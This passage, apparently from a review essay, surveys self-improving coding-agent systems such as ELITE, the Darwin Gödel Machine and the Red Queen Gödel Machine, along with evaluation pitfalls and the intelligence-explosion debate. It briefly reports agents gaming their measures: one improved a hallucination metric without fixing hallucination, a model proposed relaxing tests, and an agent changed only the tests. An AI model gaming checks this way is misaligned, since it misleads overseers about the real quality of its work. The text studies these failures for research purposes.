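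Each generation of ELITE starts from one parent. A language model reads the parent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal describes a specific limitation, a fix and the conditions under which the fix is complete. A coding agent implements each proposal separately, producing seven children that each differ from the parent in one respect.

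Simple scripts then check that each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. A coding agent compares the valid children and looks for changes that work together, duplicate each other, conflict or are incomplete. It shortlists one to three children, reads their changes in full and writes a new version of the parent that combines the compatible parts. This merged agent becomes the next parent if it passes stricter checks, including trial runs of its main functions. Otherwise the old parent stays. The process does not use benchmark results.

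In one generation, two of the children had each fixed one of two faults in the tool that runs shell commands. The first child's version reported whether a command had failed, but it timed out when a command printed a very large amount of text. The second's handled large output but did not report failures. Merging the two versions produced a tool that returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

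Merging can also correct a child's mistake. One child, from a run with another model, changed the editing tool to accept text that only roughly matched the file. When asked to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file, the tool replaced "timeout_ms" instead. The merged version accepted only differences in spaces at the ends of lines.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same starting agent and the same model in all three. Each system ran its search on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software problems. The final agents were also tested on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot, which no system had used in its search. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs, but the test counts, hours and costs of the two older systems come from the first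 run of each.

| System | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

On Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the better of the two test-driven systems, even though both had used the results of those 60 tasks to guide their search and ELITE had never seen them. On the two benchmarks that were new to all three systems, only ELITE improved noticeably. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on Pro but lost about one point on each of the other two, so most of its gain seems to have been specific to Pro.

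The same pattern appeared with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. With this model, the starting agent scored 33.3% on Pro. ELITE reached 45.6%, below the Darwin Gödel Machine (50.0%) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (48.3%), but it scored higher than both on the other two benchmarks. The test-driven systems had only one run each with this model.

ELITE was also 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. These ratios depend on how much work each system did in parallel, which differed between systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edited only one agent at a time. Cost is a fairer measure, and ELITE cost about 18% as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 27% as much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All these runs cost far less than the $22,000 run of 2025, mainly because they used a cheaper model and fewer tests.

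### Merging, testing and mechanical checks

Ren and colleagues' experiments with altered versions of ELITE suggest that something other than the choice between reading code and testing explains the difference in transfer.

| Version of ELITE | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| Task tests pick one child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
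| A language model picks one child | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparisons in pairs pick one child | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 67.7% |
| Seven proposals implemented together as one child | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| One proposal per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| No structured proposals | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% |

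The version in the second row keeps the seven children separate, runs each on 30 of the Pro tasks, and selects the one with the highest score. It reached 91.7% on Pro, the best result of any version, but required 210 tests per generation. It transferred less well than the full system, which merges the children instead of testing them. The version in the third row also leaves the children unmerged, but a language model chooses one without any tests, so comparing these two rows isolates the effect of testing. Testing added about 8 points on Pro and 2 on Verified, and lowered the Polyglot score by 2. On 50 tasks, 2 points is a single task, so testing helped on the benchmark it used and made little difference elsewhere. The full system's better transfer therefore probably came from combining several children's changes. Ren and colleagues did not try merging and testing together, which might do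 better than either.

Choosing agents by pairwise comparison, as in Fu and colleagues' search, worked about as well as the full system on both SWE-bench sets but scored only 46% on Polyglot, far below the starting agent. A judge that reads code can evidently approve an agent that works on one kind of task and fails on another. Every altered version except the one without validity checks was run only once, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

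Removing the validity checks had an effect too large to be an accident. After ten generations in which an able language model read and rewrote the code without these checks, the agent averaged 52.0% over three runs, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. ELITE avoids benchmark tasks, but it still depends on running the new code and rejecting versions that break.

The checks are crude and err in both directions. In one DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the checks rejected seven of 48 children, six of them by mistake. In two of the run's five accepted updates, they also let through merged agents that worked but solved fewer tasks than their parents. ELITE could not detect either drop, although the lineage still finished at its best score, 86.7%.

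Most of the gain in that run came from the first accepted update, after which the agent solved 81.7% of the Pro tasks. The remaining generations added only 5 points. Six of the seven children that went into that update scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Because almost any sensible edit raised the score by at least 17 points, the starting agent must have had faults that were easy to find by reading its code. The comparison is therefore less demanding than it looks, and a starting agent that was harder to improve might have separated the three systems more clearly.

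Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by starting ELITE from mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed agent, with the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5. Ten generations raised the agent's score from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. The Pro score rose more gradually here, reaching 73.3% after the first accepted update and 80.0% after the third. They report one such run and did not run the test-driven systems from the same starting point.

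Increasing the number of proposals (children) per generation from three to seven raised the average score from 70.5% to 76.1%, but increasing it to nine brought no further gain (75.6%).

The results come from a few runs with a frozen model on subsets of 50 or 60 programming tasks. ELITE also keeps a single lineage, so it cannot return to an earlier agent after a bad change, and Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive. They also expect progress to change once the faults visible in the code are repaired, because the remaining faults will depend more on how an agent behaves when it works on a task. Such faults may be impossible to find without running the agent.

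## When the test is faulty

Selection keeps candidates that score well, whatever the reason, so a faulty test can mislead the search. This can happen because the test measures something other than the goal, because some candidates score well by luck, or because the test no longer separates good candidates from better ones.

### Measures that miss the goal

Engineers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they measure something that usually correlates with it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of how this goes wrong.

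A researcher named Krcah wanted virtual creatures like Sims's to evolve the ability to jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, since a tower can't raise its lowest block by standing still. Some creatures, each with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, now scored nearly ten times as well without jumping. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

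GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to stop heavy aircraft quickly without straining them, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once. In the simulator, a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so software that braked extremely hard was scored as if it had applied no force.

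Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. A search therefore tends to find the loophole first, for the same reason that it finds a short block of correct bits before a long one. A program may need only one change to return an empty list, but several at once to sort correctly. The scores in these cases were excellent, so they didn't reveal the problem. Krcah found the trick by watching the creatures move, and Feldt became suspicious because success had come too easily.

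Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. They think digital evolution probably surprises its users most often because experimenters select for something other than what they intended.

The problem persists in systems that use language models. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues found an agent that had improved its score on a measure of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, without fixing the hallucination. Fu and colleagues noticed that the model diagnosing faults in their search occasionally proposed relaxing the test, for example by allowing more time. They blocked such changes by restricting which files an agent could edit.

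### Lucky winners

Suppose a search produces 50 agents, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests each of them on 50 tasks. The average agent solves 25, but chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be about 33, or 66%. The winner's 16-point lead over the average is due to chance, so on fresh tasks it will solve about half, like the other agents.

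Testing each agent on 500 tasks would cut this illusory gain to about 5 points. Making more agents increases it, so with 1,000 equally good agents tested on 50 tasks each, the winner's average score rises to over 72%.

A lucky score can also slow later progress. If the search never retests its winner, the score to beat stays at 33 out of 50, and a new agent that truly solves 60% of tasks has only about a one-in-six chance of beating it.

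Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Reserving separate tasks for the final choice helps, but only for a while. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) notes that repeated selection on the same reserved tasks overfits them too.

Gideoni and colleagues, whose simple methods had been competitive on mathematical bounds, encountered the curse when they used search to design scaffolds for answering mathematics questions. Each scaffold could call a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. They compared majority voting, which needs no search, with scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an earlier system called ADAS. Majority voting asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

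The searches chose their scaffolds using the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold's score came from 90 attempts, three per question. On the 2025 questions, which no search had used, the accuracy of every searched scaffold fell by more than 10% and ended up below that of majority voting, which lost only about 5%.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that would have hurt majority voting as well. Gideoni and colleagues found more direct evidence of luck when they ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same 2024 questions. The scores were lower than those that had led to the scaffolds being chosen. After the extra runs, there was also no longer a clear difference between the search methods. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

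Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be expensive, since one evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10. A scaffold would have to attempt each question more than 60 times to reduce the standard deviation of its score to half a percentage point. Gideoni and colleagues propose an "evaluation cascade", which tests every scaffold on a small set and then retests only the most promising on a larger one. They estimate that retesting the top fifth costs half as much as testing every scaffold on the larger set. For final results, they recommend at least 300 attempts.

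They also suggest comparing scaffolds by the "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. They imagine one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. A user who plans to run it many times and wants as many correct answers as possible should still prefer it.

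With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones but did only about as well as majority voting with ten answers. Better testing stopped the search from picking a poor scaffold. Repeated attempts remove only part of the noise, because a scaffold may happen to suit the 30 questions it was chosen on, and attempting them again won't reveal this.

Fu and colleagues found the same effect with coding agents on TerminalBench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They ran their search once with a language model that judged agents by reading their code and once without it. Both searches tested agents on 50 tasks. The researchers then ran the selected agents three times on the full benchmark.

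| Agent | Score during search | Average on full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Top scorer, search with judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Top scorer, search without judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

Both top scorers had solved five more tasks than the starting agent during the search, but neither beat it on the full benchmark. The agent the judge ranked highest beat it by 7.5 points. This is encouraging for selecting agents by reading their code, although the result comes from a single search.

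### Judges that evolve

Even a test that accurately measures the right thing stops being useful for selection once every candidate passes, because it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the evaluator evolve along with the agents. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

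The system searches much like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each candidate in its archive contains agents that do the work, agents that judge it and an agent that can edit them all. The search runs in stages, and one frozen judge grades all the work in a stage so that the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, new judges evolve, and the system scores them against an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a new judge takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current one. If that happens, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because a pass from a lenient judge is worth less than one from a strict judge.

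The system ranks judges by a cautious estimate of their success rate, to avoid promoting one that was just lucky. A judge's true success rate has a 95% chance of being higher than this estimate. A judge that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate below 64%. One that is right on 80 of 100 gets an estimate over 72% and ranks higher, despite its lower observed success rate.

The best evidence that a fixed judge becomes less useful over time comes from writing research papers, a task with no answer key. By the end of a run with a fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writing agent's papers were accepted, although half of the human-written papers in the anchor had been rejected. From then on, the reviewer's decisions could not distinguish a better writing agent from a worse one.

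Evolving the reviewers led to writers that also did better with other reviewers. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers, but no humans, judge 100 papers from each writer. On average, the reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by a Red Queen writer and 21.8% of papers by a writer from a search that used a fixed reviewer and about the same resources. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but without it the averages are still 42% and 26%. A more serious weakness is that the reviewers hardly agreed on what a good paper is. One accepted 2% of the Red Queen writer's papers and another accepted 81%.

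The benefit is less certain in programming, where tests can settle whether the code works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of the 28 reserved tasks, and an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

The code reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The search produced its best coding agent after replacing the reviewer three times, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than four-fifths of the patches that failed the tests. The last was far stricter, accepting 21% of failing patches but only 35% of working ones. The coding agent may have benefited instead from edits to code it shared with the reviewer, or its lead may be due to chance.

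A search can also keep the same judge and change the tasks. Iacob and colleagues used the robot-training task from the Hyperagents experiments and put steadily larger obstacles in the walking robot's path. When the final test required jumping, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them.

An evolving judge adds the risk that agent and judge drift together. If judges scored higher by approving the agents' work, both could keep raising their scores while the work got worse. The anchor is meant to prevent this, but it can check a judge only on the kind of work it contains. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was the most accurate on human-written papers, at 88%. It accepted 45% of them, but 64% to 86% of the AI-written papers, depending on the writer.

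Iacob and colleagues therefore collect the AI-written papers that a reviewer accepted before being replaced, and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the human-written papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers, although its accuracy on the human-written papers was only 80%. This reward is appropriate only if the collected papers deserved rejection. If the writers had really improved, the reward would train reviewers to reject good papers.

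The results on mathematical proofs contain a possible sign of drift. Three automated graders marked proofs of 20 olympiad problems. The grader that had evolved alongside the best Red Queen prover gave full marks to 12 of that prover's proofs, while the other two gave them to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 proofs by a human-designed prover. The co-evolved grader agreed best with human grades on other proofs, so it may have recognised good work that the others missed. The numbers are also small. But without the co-evolved grader's marks, the Red Queen prover no longer leads, averaging 4.03 points out of 7 against 4.08 for the human-designed one.

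Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that judges can drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased. A good anchor keeps judges accurate but also ties them to its labels, so it can't by itself produce a judge with better standards than the people who supplied those labels.

### When a system judges its own changes

Direct self-improvement can avoid fitting a benchmark by not using one. Ren and colleagues' ELITE developed scaffolds by reading code, and these transferred better to new benchmarks. The scaffold it developed with DeepSeek also outperformed those of two rival systems on all three benchmarks when run with Qwen, and the one it developed with Qwen came first or second when run with DeepSeek.

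But something still has to decide which changes to keep. If a system uses its own judgement for this, that judgement becomes the evaluator and can fail in the same ways as a benchmark.

A test can measure the wrong thing. A Gödel machine proves only that a rewrite is better according to its utility function, and *The New AI* notes that this function can be arbitrary. If the function were Krcah's first measure of jumping, the machine might prove that it should build a tower. Its proof would rule out a lucky score but not a badly chosen goal. A language model that reads code may favour code that looks well designed over code that works, which may be why ELITE did badly on Polyglot when it chose agents by comparing code in pairs.

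Judgements are also noisy. A system that always adopts the change with the highest predicted benefit will tend to choose changes whose benefit it has overestimated, just as a search tends to choose candidates with lucky scores. Fu and colleagues tested two judges on TerminalBench that ranked the agents about equally well overall. Among the five agents each judge ranked highest, the weaker judge put only half of the pairs in the right order, no better than guessing, while the stronger judge got every pair right. The weaker judge could separate good agents from poor ones but could not reliably pick the best, which is what the final choice requires.

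A judge can also stop being informative once it can't recognise the faults that remain. The lenient code reviewers in the Red Queen search had this problem from the start. The risk is greater when the same frozen model writes and judges the changes, because it is likely to miss the same faults when judging that it missed when writing. Fu and colleagues got their best results with a judge that was a stronger model than the one running the agent, so those results aren't evidence that a system can judge itself equally well.

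Reading code and running tests can still correct each other, because they often miss different faults. In the TerminalBench search with a judge, the top-scoring agent's main new feature was a step that checked its own work. The judge saw from the code that this step was off by default and would probably do nothing in a normal run, which the agent's score of 19 out of 50 did not reveal.

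## One system or many: where progress would come from

Most leading AI companies concentrate on one large general-purpose model at a time and then build its successor. Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve and a partner in the Darwin Gödel Machine, plans instead to build "adaptive architectures that collectively self-improve" at a laboratory announced in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. The company models this approach on biological evolution and expects it to work with modest computing power.

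The case for evolutionary search rests on the claim that a population of machines can drive progress. Different members try different things, selection keeps what works, and later members build on it, so no single machine has to be brilliant. The rival claim, which goes back to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, is that a system that improves itself also gets better at making improvements, while selection keeps working at much the same rate however good its products become. If that is right, one self-improving system would eventually overtake any population, even if it started far behind.

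### Growth with and without feedback

A simple equation shows what the second claim requires. Let *A* stand for a system's ability, and suppose that whatever improves the system never changes, like the mutation operator in a basic genetic algorithm. If it adds ability at a constant rate *c*, then

d*A*/d*t* = *c*

If the system improves itself, the rate depends on its current ability:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ

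The exponent *p* determines how strongly a system's ability affects its rate of progress. Doubling ability makes progress 1.4 times as fast if *p* is 0.5, twice as fast if *p* is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if *p* is 1.5. In the table, every system starts with an ability of 1, and *c* is 0.1 per month.

| Month | Fixed improver | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
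| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 55 | |

With *p* = 0.5, the system pulls ahead of the fixed improver, but its first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 months. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes 7 months. With *p* = 1.5, the first three take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that this infinity only means that something missing from the equation must take over before then.

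These cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After five months, the four abilities are 1.5, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8, and real measurements of ability are noisy.

The equation also assumes that every gain takes effect at once, but a better model can't help with research until someone has trained it. Suppose the system with *p* = 1.5 can apply its gains only once every five months. Its ability in month 20 is 8.8 instead of infinite, although it still passes 4,000 in month 40. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that no exponent can produce an infinity if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time. To produce one, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite.

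The exponent *p* also depends on the scale used to measure ability. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same improvement can be linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of winning. Likewise, a self-improver with *p* = 1 on one scale looks like a fixed improver on a logarithmic scale. The claim that selection works at a constant rate while self-improvement accelerates therefore means little unless both are measured on the same scale.

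### What would set the exponent

Economists have a model of research that splits *p* into parts. If *L* researchers work with technology at level *A*, progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *kLᵐA*¹⁻ⁿ

The exponent *m* is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent *n* is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *n*, which is below 1.

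Now suppose that AI systems do the research on a fixed amount of computing power, and that *A* measures how efficiently they use it. The amount of research labour *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, so

*p* = 1 + *m* − *n*

Growth is faster than exponential only if *m* is larger than *n*. If *m* is 0.7, for example, *p* is 1.3 when *n* is 0.4 but only 0.5 when *n* is 1.2. The model covers only cheaper AI labour, but smarter systems might find ideas that a larger number of less able ones would miss.

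Research also needs experiments. If a laboratory has the computing power for fifty large experiments a month, doubling the number of AI researchers mostly lengthens the queue, and *m* falls towards zero. A better researcher can still learn more from each experiment. If an AI system chose experiments that each taught it twice as much, it would learn as much from fifty as it would otherwise have learned from a hundred.

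For agents with a frozen model, the exponent is probably low. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might find some improvements but is very unlikely to take off while the model stays the same. ELITE fits this pattern. In the run its developers examined closely, most of the gain came from the first accepted update. AlphaEvolve's improvements do feed back into the model it uses, but the effect is small. It shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, and at that rate halving it would take 69 rounds.

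### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in the ability of one AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection had acted on the brains of human ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and that brains had improved at a steady or gently rising pace. Human brains then stayed much the same while the store of knowledge they worked on grew roughly exponentially. Neither the brains nor the knowledge redesigned the process that was improving them, but an AI that rewrote its own ways of thinking would.

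His post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the difference to compound interest. A friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, spends the $500 it pays each year, and plans to keep renewing it. After 50 years the friend will have collected $25,000 and will still own a $10,000 bond. Reinvesting the payments at the same rate would have turned the original $10,000 into about $115,000.

Yudkowsky expected a closed loop either to peter out or to explode. He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would have exactly the strength needed for progress at a comfortable human pace. In the growth equation, however, any *p* between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues indefinitely while slowing in percentage terms, and *p* = 1 gives compound interest, which doesn't explode either. But Yudkowsky expected jumps rather than a smooth curve, for instance when an AI acquired far more computers or became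 able to do AI theory as well as human researchers, and he declined to make quantitative predictions for that reason. He also thought that a machine's natural pace was likely to be either much slower or much faster than a human one, which is a claim about *c* and could be true for any value of *p*.

*Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between an imaginary believer and a sceptic, takes up the objection that returns diminish. The believer points out that brains kept getting larger during human evolution, which suggests that extra brainpower was still worth having. This is reasonable evidence about brains, but we can infer little from it about how hard the next idea in AI research will be to find.

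Yudkowsky was also doubtful about groups, writing that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. He didn't think a thousand scientists who have collectively read every paper in a field are equal to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. In his view, people divide large problems among many minds because they can't build one big mind, and they lose a great deal by having to communicate in words.

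Hanson considered, as an investor might, an imaginary company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, in addition to a few key ones.

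Yudkowsky answered that feedback in Engelbart's team was too weak. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and on how much each success contributes to the next. This is a fair reply, since better software didn't change the team members' brains.

Hanson had made a more general argument in *Two draft papers*, an earlier mailing-list exchange. A person can share ideas within their own head far more easily than with anyone else. Yet one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation comes from ideas shared between people. An AI that was only somewhat better at sharing knowledge internally would therefore still fall behind everyone else combined, and would need an enormous advantage to pull ahead alone.

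Hanson also argued that the winner's lead shrinks when information leaks, because competitors can see and copy what the winner does. He thought farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information had become leakier. Yudkowsky later raised a similar point. If knowledge produces more knowledge, he argued, the leading country should be pulling far ahead of the others, and the obvious reason it isn't is that knowledge crosses borders.

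Much of the disagreement is about whether a few deep insights or many small ones matter most. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson describing the scenario he doubts, in which one AI and a small team find a big innovation in software architecture. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a partial counterexample, because a single architectural idea mattered a great deal. But its inventors at Google published it in 2017, and their rivals adopted it.

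Progress since 2008 has looked more like what Hanson described. Between November 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released new flagship models, and no small team has pulled far ahead of the others by having its system rewrite itself. This is a weak test of Yudkowsky's view, though, because he expected the main jump only after an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

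### Evolution can improve how it varies

In his contrast, Yudkowsky treats selection as a fixed process for making improvements. That is accurate for a genetic algorithm with a constant mutation rate, but evolution can also change how it produces variants.

The simplest method is to let each candidate carry its own mutation size, or step size. Suppose the goal is to find the lowest point of a large bowl. Steps of about a metre work well from a hundred metres away, but from ten centimetres away they nearly always overshoot. In a self-adjusting evolution strategy, a child inherits its parent's step size with a small random change, then uses the new step size to mutate everything else. The score depends only on where the child lands, but children with suitable step sizes land in good places more often, so good step sizes survive along with good positions. A search with a fixed step size stalls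 near the bottom, whereas one that adjusts well keeps halving the remaining distance in about the same number of trials each time.

In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious version that he called meta-evolution. The programs that mutate and recombine other programs also evolve, and selection favours those that produce successful programs. Another level of programs can modify these mutating and recombining programs, with no fixed limit on the number of levels.

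Autoconstructive evolution, a term coined by the computer scientist Lee Spector, removes the separate levels by making each program build its own offspring. In one such system, the programs manipulate stacks of data, one of which holds code. Whatever a program leaves on the code stack when it finishes becomes its child, so a program can copy itself, alter the copy or write something different. Tierra and Avida contain a limited form of this, because their programs copy themselves instruction by instruction. Preliminary evidence suggests that the programs' methods of reproduction change substantially during a run.

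So selection isn't restricted to a constant rate, but it gets only weak signals about how to vary. A better way of making children gives a lineage no advantage until the children, or their children, score well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper found that an agent's own score was only weakly correlated with that of its best descendant. The signal can even be misleading, because most mutations do harm. A lineage can often gain in the short run by mutating less, even if it then stops finding improvements. Hyperagents avoid part of this problem, because a language model can read the record of earlier attempts and rewrite the editing procedure directly.

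### What lineages gain by sharing

Hanson's argument depends on sharing, and an ordinary family tree of agents allows very little of it. If an agent on one branch of the Darwin Gödel Machine invents a useful tool, agents on other branches have to invent it again. In 2026, three groups tried letting agents learn from other branches.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, select two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and whose solved tasks differ from those of similar agents. Each parent contributes its past code changes and the full record of a task it failed. Both parents read the pooled material, then rewrite their own code.

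*Mendel Gödel Machine* adds two kinds of comparison to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. An agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failure on a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. Neither comparison requires extra tests, because the archive already holds records of these attempts.

In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the records of the whole population. Before an agent is rewritten, a language model compares every available attempt at one task, counts the outcomes, suggests what separates the successes from the failures, and lists the files to inspect. The same model then checks this suggestion against the chosen agent's code and proposes a change.

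| System | Compared with | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | 71.0% against 56.7% | 88.3% against 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 78.3% against 73.3% | 93.2% against 77.9% |
| Population-wide comparison | Group-Evolving Agents | 72.1% against 68.9% | 96.7% against 90.8% |

The figures are comparable only within a row, because the three groups used different models and sets of tasks. The two systems in each row used the same models and either made the same number of agents or ran the same number of tests.

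Weng and colleagues also identified nine tool features that had raised scores. Their best agent had eight of them, while the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. Other agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine run had found the missing four, but on branches that never led to its best agent. This is good evidence that isolating branches wastes discoveries. The number of earlier agents each best agent drew on, 17 for Weng and colleagues and 9 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, is less informative, because a system that shows every agent two histories will naturally produce more ancestors. The two systems also chose parents differently, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

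In a separate test, Weng and colleagues planted bugs in agents' code. Agents that could consult a partner without the bug repaired it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for agents working alone. The partner came from the same parent group, so its records may have contained something close to the fix.

Comparing failures helps because it narrows the possible causes. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of an agent's code, and one of them is faulty. A random guess is right one time in ten. If a second failure has the same cause but involves only three of those parts, the chance of guessing correctly rises to one in three. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves a general version of this, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures had unrelated causes, the agent would look in the wrong place.

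Its ablations on Polyglot support the argument. Without comparisons between lineages, the score dropped from 93.2% to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. Without comparisons between tasks, it dropped to 79.7%. The full system's improvements also transferred better to SWE-bench Pro tasks not used in the search, where its agent scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. The experiments used few independent runs, but a drop of nearly 19 points on about 60 Polyglot tasks is large enough to take seriously.

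Yan and colleagues began instead with the observation that, in one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population as a whole had solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than its best member had. They took this to mean that useful abilities were scattered among the agents. In one example, of 17 agents that attempted the same repair task, six succeeded, ten submitted nothing and one changed only the tests. Allowing more retries had not reliably prevented empty submissions. Comparing the attempts suggested that the problem lay in the code that ends an attempt, which never checked whether the agent had produced a repair. The next agent added that check.

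With this method, the average gap on the search tasks between the share solved by the whole population and the share solved by its best agent fell from 14.2 to 10.0 points on SWE-bench and from 14.4 to 0.6 on Polyglot. The populations solved about as many tasks as before, so the method mainly produced a single agent that could solve tasks different agents had solved separately.

Part of the original gap was probably luck. If twenty agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task, at least one will solve it 88% of the time, even if they all have the same abilities. Yan and colleagues' retests show the effect within a single agent. The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents averaged 92% over five attempts at the Polyglot search tasks, but solved every task at least once. In the same retests, the agent that had scored 100% during the population-wide search averaged 96%, so its lead shrank from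 10 points to 4.

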